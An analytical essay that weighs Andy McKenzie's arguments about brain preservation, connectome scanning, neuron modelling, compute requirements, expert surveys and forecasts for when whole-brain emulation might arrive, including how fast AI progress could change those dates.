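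Damage also makes the scan harder. McKenzie guesses that a map of an intact connectome needs fewer than about 100 kinds of molecule. To reconstruct a damaged one, he expects to need a precise map of individual molecules throughout the brain, including the breakdown products of structures that have fallen apart. He allows an exception if ultrastructure is enough and the brain has very little damage, but he considers both conditions unlikely.

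Payne and colleagues imaged 23 kinds of protein in seven rounds of staining and washing. At that rate, 100 kinds would take about 30 rounds, and all 6,620 or so synaptic proteins would take about 2,000. A repair might not need them all, but finding out would probably require a different technology. A cheap, quick preservation might therefore make revival much more expensive.

### Whether today's microscopes should set the standard

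Sellers of poor preservation can also use inference as an excuse, claiming that future scientists will work out what was there, and nobody alive today can prove them wrong. McKenzie concedes that this "allows for all sorts of wishful thinking, lack of urgency, and swindling", but still expects inference to be essential to any revival.

Hayworth has proposed a stricter test, in which today's electron microscopes must be able to trace the connectome through the preserved tissue. Nectome, a company that sells brain preservation, also uses this standard. It combines aldehyde fixation with chemicals that prevent ice, and says the procedure must begin within 12 minutes of death. Nectome therefore accepts only people who schedule the procedure in advance, together with a medically assisted death.

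In a 2026 comment to Nectome, Andy_McKenzie agreed that fixation after an assisted death gives the best quality available, but called traceability "more of a rule-in than rule-out standard". Passing the test is good evidence that the wiring survived, but failing is much weaker evidence that it was lost, because a future scan might use molecules to follow branches that look broken today. In another comment, McKenzie compared such tests to the substitute measures that doctors use when the real outcome is years away, and disagreed with those proposed so far.

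McKenzie is right that failing to trace a branch does not prove the information is gone. But if a standard can only confirm success, customers can't use it to learn that a preservation has failed. McKenzie partly makes up for this by recommending that preservation organisations take small biopsies and check the shapes of cell membranes, which are fragile and hard to reconstruct. He also acknowledges that no method, including his employer's, has yet been shown to preserve the entire connectome of a human brain. Each side's standard also suits its business, since a looser one allows more preservations after unexpected deaths.

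Someone else in the Nectome discussion suggested an experiment that could narrow the disagreement. Researchers would preserve the brains of mice in which a few neurons glow, using a different delay for different brains. They would then trace those neurons in images with the glow removed and check the traces against the glow. Adding natural barcodes to the traced images would test McKenzie's idea directly.

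### Predicting what each cell does

McKenzie expects that once proofreading is fast, the main bottleneck will be "understanding how the brain works on a mechanistic level". Even a perfect map is static, so simulating the brain's activity also requires functional models.

McKenzie thinks the speed of progress depends on how much of the work can be done by computation. If a program could learn to predict a cell's electrical behaviour from its molecules, as Kording and colleagues propose, researchers could run it on every cell in a scanned brain, and each extra cell would require only more computing time. If the predictions failed for many types of cell, researchers would have to keep cells of each type alive in the laboratory and record from them. Faster computers would do little to speed up that work, and some of the changes involved in learning take days.

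Such a program matters more for a preserved brain, because there is no activity to record. Schons considers activity and wiring from the same animal the "gold standard" for building a model, but even in living animals, the best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and about one million of a mouse's 70 million. Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function directly from structure as an unsolved problem. They want more experiments that switch particular neurons on or off, because watching a brain often isn't enough to determine a model's parameters.

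The fruit fly shows how far a modeller can get with wiring and very simple neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly's roughly 140,000 brain neurons. Each one follows a "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule, which in its basic form is:

*τ dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + input*

The voltage *V* rises when excitatory signals arrive and leaks back towards its resting value *V_rest* at a speed set by *τ*. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. The connectome determines which neurons receive the signal and how strongly.

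Shiu's team stimulated the model's taste neurons as if the fly had tasted sugar. The activity spread through the wiring in patterns that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model also reproduced part of the circuit for grooming. These results are impressive for such a simple rule. But as Schons points out, most of the virtual brain stayed silent, and the model did not fly, learn or court.

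In 2026 Eon, a company that Shiu had joined, connected a model of this kind to a simulated body and announced the result as an uploaded fly. Hayworth objected to the wording. Aurelia Song, who co-founded Eon and also runs Nectome, defended it as a "partial upload". A critic on LessWrong replied that the movements came from a separate controller, which a Swiss team had built from the behaviour of real flies and which could make the body walk without any brain model.

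The model does have synaptic weights, which it estimates from the wiring, so the critic exaggerated in saying it had none. But the critic's main objection is sound. If the body can walk without the brain, its walking is no evidence that the brain model works. McKenzie would also need a human emulation to contain what a particular person had learned, and nobody has shown that this model contains anything a particular fly had learned.

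### Running the model

McKenzie gives no estimate of the computing power an emulation would need, but Sandberg and Bostrom estimated it for each level of their scale. More recently, Schons, who led the work on Zanichelli and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimated that emulating a human brain using the simplest neuron models would need about 10¹⁹ operations per second, 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory and 20,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI. The last column below shows how many GPUs Sandberg and Bostrom's figures would require, based on Schons' ratio of operations to GPUs.

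| Roadmap level | Operations per second | Memory in terabytes | Equivalent in GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10²² | 10,000 | 20 million |
| 6, metabolome | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 20 billion |
| 7, proteome | 10²⁶ | 10 million | 200 billion |

For simple neurons, the two estimates are within a factor of ten of each other, even though they were made almost two decades apart. The newer one is higher for processing and lower for memory. Zanichelli and colleagues say the main hardware limits at the scale of mammal brains are now memory and the speed of the links between chips.

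A 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China ran into this problem. It used 14,000 GPUs to model 86 billion neurons, but ran at 1/120th of natural speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The GPUs were idle for much of that time because they needed data from one another. The researchers had also guessed the wiring from an MRI scan and cut the synapses to about 600 per neuron, so the simulation tested the hardware without reproducing a particular person's brain.

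The experts at the 2007 workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, a range over which the processing requirement grows ten-million-fold. An emulation based on McKenzie's molecular map would not necessarily fall at the top of that range. If a program can turn a synapse's molecules into a few numbers for a simple equation, the computer only has to run the equation. The finished emulation could therefore need either one large data centre or more chips than anyone could build, depending on the functional models.

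## Whether and when emulation will be possible

Nobody has the functional models yet, so forecasts of emulation depend heavily on expert opinion. McKenzie takes his date from a survey of neuroscientists that he helped run. He has also helped survey people who work in brain preservation.

### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, describe a survey they ran between August and October 2024. They emailed researchers who had published on engrams or on related microscopy, and 33 of the 273 with working addresses replied (12.1 per cent). They also emailed people listed in the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 of 3,830 replied (7.3 per cent). They offered $75 or $20 for about 20 minutes' work.

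With response rates this low, the sample could easily be biased. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it probably didn't attract uploading enthusiasts in particular. But only 230 of the 312 respondents finished, and the questions about emulation came near the end. Those who dropped out were similar in age, education and publication record to those who finished, though some may still have left because they found the questions silly. Two of the three authors, McKenzie and Kendziorra, work in brain preservation.

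Most respondents (70.5 per cent) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular details. But a majority also thought that reading a memory would require measuring at least some individual biomolecules. Together, these views fit McKenzie's sparse annotation quite well, although the researchers did not ask about it directly.

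For the preservation questions, respondents had to imagine a laboratory animal whose brain had been preserved flawlessly by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the brain and then stores it at very low temperature. The median respondent gave a 41 per cent chance that such a brain would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories", but the answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent.

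For another question, respondents had to suppose that scientists had a detailed structural map of one animal's brain and recordings of brain activity from other members of its species. The median chance they gave that scientists could in theory build an emulation with the original's memories was 40 per cent. This is oddly close to the 41 per cent for decoding a few memories, since an emulation should need far more information. Many respondents may have been expressing a general feeling about whether structure is enough. In the comments, some called their own answers "wild speculation".

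The engram researchers were less hopeful than the conference group about decoding memories, with a median estimate of 30 per cent compared with 50 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 33 engram researchers, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of a species. The medians were:

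| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The 2125 date for human emulation is approximate because respondents picked from a fixed list, on which the nearest options were 2095 and 2150. Someone who expected emulation in 2112 would have chosen 2125. The question also covered any human brain, including one that scientists had recorded for years while its owner was alive, so emulating somebody who died in 2025 could take longer.

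### Whether structure is enough without recordings

When respondents chose what might be needed to read memories besides a snapshot of the brain's structure, the most popular choice, at 46.5 per cent, was measurements of changing neural activity. Their median estimate of the chance of emulation rose from 40 to 62 per cent when they could assume recordings from the same animal. McKenzie concludes that the main objection to preservation is that structure alone is not enough and that an emulator would need recordings from each living brain. If that is right, people already in storage could not be emulated, because nobody can record activity from a fixed brain.

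The rise to 62 per cent is hard to interpret, though, because the question about recordings also asked respondents to assume a map at whatever level of detail turned out to matter. Some of the rise may therefore reflect fewer doubts about the scan. Even assuming both the recordings and the map, the median respondent was far from certain, so a lack of recordings explains only part of the scepticism.

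Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain stores memories, even apart from the question of emulation. *What makes memories last*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, describes a "conceptual chasm" between researchers who look for memories in static synapses and those who look for them in changing groups of active neurons. Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions.

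McKenzie replies that long-term memories survive cardiac arrest, so they must be stored in stable physical patterns. He accepts that scientists will need recordings to learn how structure produces function, but thinks the recordings can come from other brains. Once scientists know the general rules, they can apply them to a brain that nobody recorded.

This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks ongoing activity holds the memories, but a weaker one to a neuroscientist who agrees that memories are in the structure but doubts that anyone could interpret it without having observed that particular brain's activity. McKenzie also compares the objection to an old criticism of AI language models, that a file of static numbers could never understand anything. The comparison shows that a static record can be enough for someone who knows how to run it. Engineers know exactly how to run a language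 model, but nobody knows how to do this for a brain.

McKenzie makes the testable prediction that scientists will decode more and more information from static brains over the coming years and decades, and eventually build emulations. He expects the demand for recordings to look weaker with each circuit decoded. He thinks the chance that good preservation keeps the critical information is higher than the survey's median but below 100 per cent, though he gives no figure. He suggests that other people might do better to use 41 per cent, and he wants someone to repeat the survey to see whether opinion moves towards his.

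Aspirational Neuroscience, a group that Hayworth runs, offers $100,000 to anyone who can decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of synaptic connections. The prize was still on offer when the podcast Brain Inspired recorded a panel about it. The panellists discussed how slow proofreading is, as well as more basic problems, such as what counts as a memory and which memories are trivial. The prize has clarified these difficulties but has not yet led to a decoded memory.

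If nobody wins it, that would not count heavily against McKenzie, because he thinks a map needs molecular labels as well as connections. A win would be very good evidence for him, since it would show that even a less detailed map can contain a readable memory.

A mouse experiment gives an idea of how far the field has got. According to *Study illuminates the structural features of memory formation*, a summary from the US National Institute of Mental Health, researchers permanently labelled neurons in the hippocampus that were active while mice learned a conditioning task. About a week later, they reconstructed the neurons' connections using electron microscopy and AI. The labelled neurons had extended their connections through swellings that each contact several other cells, but they were not much more likely to connect with one another than with other neurons. Carboncopies (2025), a foundation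 that promotes brain emulation, featured the work in a journal club linked to the prize.

The experiment supports McKenzie's view that learning leaves visible marks. But the researchers knew which neurons to examine because they had labelled them in living mice, and they found what those neurons had in common, not what any mouse had learned. The result also makes decoding look harder, because if the neurons involved in a memory don't connect mainly with each other, a decoder can't find the memory by searching the map for clusters of tightly connected neurons.

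### What people in the preservation field expect

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who work or have worked on preservation. The researchers invited 46 people from their own networks and a conference on the subject, and 22 replied.

Respondents estimated the chance that each proposed revival method would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved in 2025 or earlier. The average was 62 per cent for emulation, 53 per cent for molecular nanotechnology and 23 per cent for conventional cell repair. In his post, McKenzie rounds the first two to around 50 to 60 per cent. Fourteen of the 22 respondents expected emulation to arrive first, and another expected this at least for people preserved before 2025. Five chose cell repair and two chose nanotechnology.

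McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is probably more optimistic than scientists in general. People who think revival is impossible rarely spend years working on preservation. The questions also favoured high estimates, because respondents had to assume that preservation organisations survive and that technology advances as far as it ever will, and reviving a single person would count as success.

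The neuroscientists gave 40 per cent for an animal with flawless preservation, while the practitioners gave 62 per cent for real people, many of whom had much worse preservation. The difference in wording may explain some of this gap, but selection probably explains a good deal of it. The practitioners' ranking of the three methods is more useful than their percentages, because a general enthusiasm for revival should raise all three.

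### McKenzie's date and the missing AI

In *Why I'm not trying to freeze and revive a mouse*, McKenzie says the neuroscientists' median of 2125 "seems like a reasonable estimate to me". He gives no range of his own. He expects such a long wait because of the difficulty of understanding how the brain works mechanistically, rather than of scanning it.

His caveat about AI comes earlier in the post, where he discusses when a person might be frozen and revived in good health. He finds other people's dates for this too early, then adds that he is "not factoring in truly transformative AI". He admits that this might be an "Everest regression", a reference to the joke that Everest is at room temperature once you control for altitude. Leaving out AI could likewise remove the factor that matters most. McKenzie doesn't repeat the caveat alongside the 2125 date, but it presumably applies there too,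 because he describes it as a problem for predictions about the late 21st century in general.

McKenzie sounds a little more confident in an older comment, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as AndyMcKenzie. He saw a "high likelihood" of a future with emulation, settlements on other planets or both in "the next century or sooner". Either development would satisfy that prediction, so it isn't a separate estimate for emulation.

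### The video game before the transistor

Because of the long wait, McKenzie also compares revival research to writing a video game before the transistor was invented. An enthusiast with only vacuum tubes could not have made the game or sped up the transistor's invention, so the best plan was to survive until transistors existed. For someone who might die before revival is possible, the equivalent is good preservation.

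The analogy works well for molecular nanotechnology, whose basic machines do not exist, but less well for emulation. Laboratories already have electron microscopes, complete wiring diagrams of small brains and crude working models of them. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a simulation of an entire mouse cortex that tracks ion flows and voltages in many compartments of each neuron. The simulation does not emulate a particular mouse, but it is far beyond the vacuum-tube stage.

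McKenzie also says that nobody can change the pace of the underlying technologies without billions of dollars. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that a smaller project, to emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons, would cost in the low hundreds of millions, and that such emulations could arrive within the decade. It treats data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Such a project could greatly help preservation researchers by showing which measurements improve a model and which are unnecessary.

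McKenzie's argument is stronger if it is only about reviving preserved people. Neuroscience already attracts funders who have no interest in revival. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, although there are doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. A model isn't an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense just because it matches data, but the measurements could still be useful to people working on emulation. One more researcher would add little to an effort of that size but could add much more to preservation, where few people work.

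Still, McKenzie's own prediction depends on decoding experiments, which are an early form of revival research. The analogy is a poor reason to delay these experiments, because they are possible now and they test whether preservation keeps what it needs to.

### Dates for hardware and dates for a working emulation

Many early forecasts concern only when computers will be powerful enough. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated when a given budget would buy enough processing power to run a human brain in real time. Their fast trend, from supercomputers, has processing power per dollar growing tenfold every 3.7 years. Their slow trend, from ordinary computers, has it growing tenfold every 6.4 years. They give dates for a budget of $1 million and a correction for $1 billion, which together produce this table:

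| Roadmap level | $1 million, fast trend | $1 million, slow trend | $1 billion, fast trend | $1 billion, slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neural network | 2019 | 2042 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 2033 | 2068 | 2022 | 2049 |
| 6, metabolome | 2044 | 2087 | 2033 | 2068 |

They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough.

Some of these dates have passed. At Schons' ratio of operations to GPUs, level 4 needs about 2,000 GPUs, so a $1 million budget would allow $500 for each. Data-centre GPUs cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the fast trend's date of 2019 was wrong. A $1 billion budget would allow $500,000 for each GPU, which is more than enough, so the slow trend's date of 2023 looks about right. If the slow trend continues, a billion-dollar project could afford the hardware for level 5 in about 2049.

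None of this shows that anyone would have a brain model to run. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely limits were computing power and money for large scanning facilities. McKenzie expects the limit to be neuroscience, and the silent regions of the fruit fly model suggest he is right so far.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to date the whole project. In each of 100,000 simulated futures, the model drew random values for the level of detail needed, the budget, the growth of computing power and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. Emulation arrived only when the slowest part was ready:

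*T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))*

The median date for emulation was 2064, and in half of the successful futures it came between 2053 and 2080. It came before 2040 in only 2.4 per cent. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

The median excludes the 20 per cent of futures in which computers never become good enough. Counting those as failures would move it to the early 2070s. Sandberg also assumed that neuroscientists can solve the problem of turning scans into models, and he put no limit on the scanning budget. Imaging one human brain with today's microscopes could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so the 8 per cent figure for scanning looks too low. When Sandberg used an older set of computer prices, neuroscience became the most common bottleneck, at 51 per cent. He advises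 readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt" because the inputs are largely his own guesses.

Recent forecasts from people close to the work are earlier than McKenzie's. Schons's optimistic estimate is that the first convincing mouse emulation will come in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion, and the first human one will come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. This estimate depends on first emulating a brain with under a million neurons. Schons says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, to as late as the late 2090s.

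A May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, says human emulation is likely "a few decades away" and gives three to eight years for zebrafish and fruit flies. It quotes Anton Arkhipov, a researcher there, on how much the data on cells and wiring have improved, but he gives no date. Arkhipov and Schons helped to write the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, and Sandberg advised on it, so these forecasts are not independent.

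The neuroscientists' median estimate for emulating a worm was 2045, yet the Allen Institute article forecasts a complete fly emulation by about 2034. Different standards may explain much of the gap. In the survey, an emulation had to behave so much like the original that nobody could tell them apart, and a model could be very useful to biologists long before it passed that test. The stricter standard is the relevant one for a person hoping to keep their memories, which is a reason to prefer the later estimates.

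### What fast AI progress does to 2125

In a forum exchange with Matthew Barnett, McKenzie agreed that "pure software AGI is very likely to happen sooner than brain emulation". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the forecast of 2125. If AGI comes decades before emulation, it will be available to work on emulation, so a forecast that ignores AGI describes a future McKenzie doesn't expect. He hasn't published an adjusted date. The neuroscientists answered in 2024, and nobody asked them how much help from AI they were assuming.

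AI should help most with the parts of the work that computers can do, such as proofreading and predicting a cell's behaviour from its molecules. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) argue that AI will drive much of the further progress in mapping and understanding brain wiring. AI agents already write much of the code at the leading AI companies and assist with their research, so some of this help could come soon.

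Experiments are harder to speed up. An emulation project would still have to grow neurons, slice tissue and wait for microscopes, then repeat the work whenever a test on mice revealed a missing molecule. Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply across dozens of sequential steps, many of which involve handling tissue.

These delays could easily add years or decades, but they are unlikely to add most of a century once AI could design the experiments and run the laboratories. So on McKenzie's own assumptions, 2125 is probably too late a date, unless AI progress stalls or emulation turns out to need far more molecular detail than he expects.

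Fast AI progress could also reduce the demand for emulations. Barnett argued that by the time anyone can simulate a human brain, AI will already be better at almost any cognitive task, so emulations won't be competitive. McKenzie answered that people would by then fear an AI takeover and would work hard to make emulations that could keep up with AI. If Barnett is right, the money for scanning human brains may have to come from people who want to revive someone.
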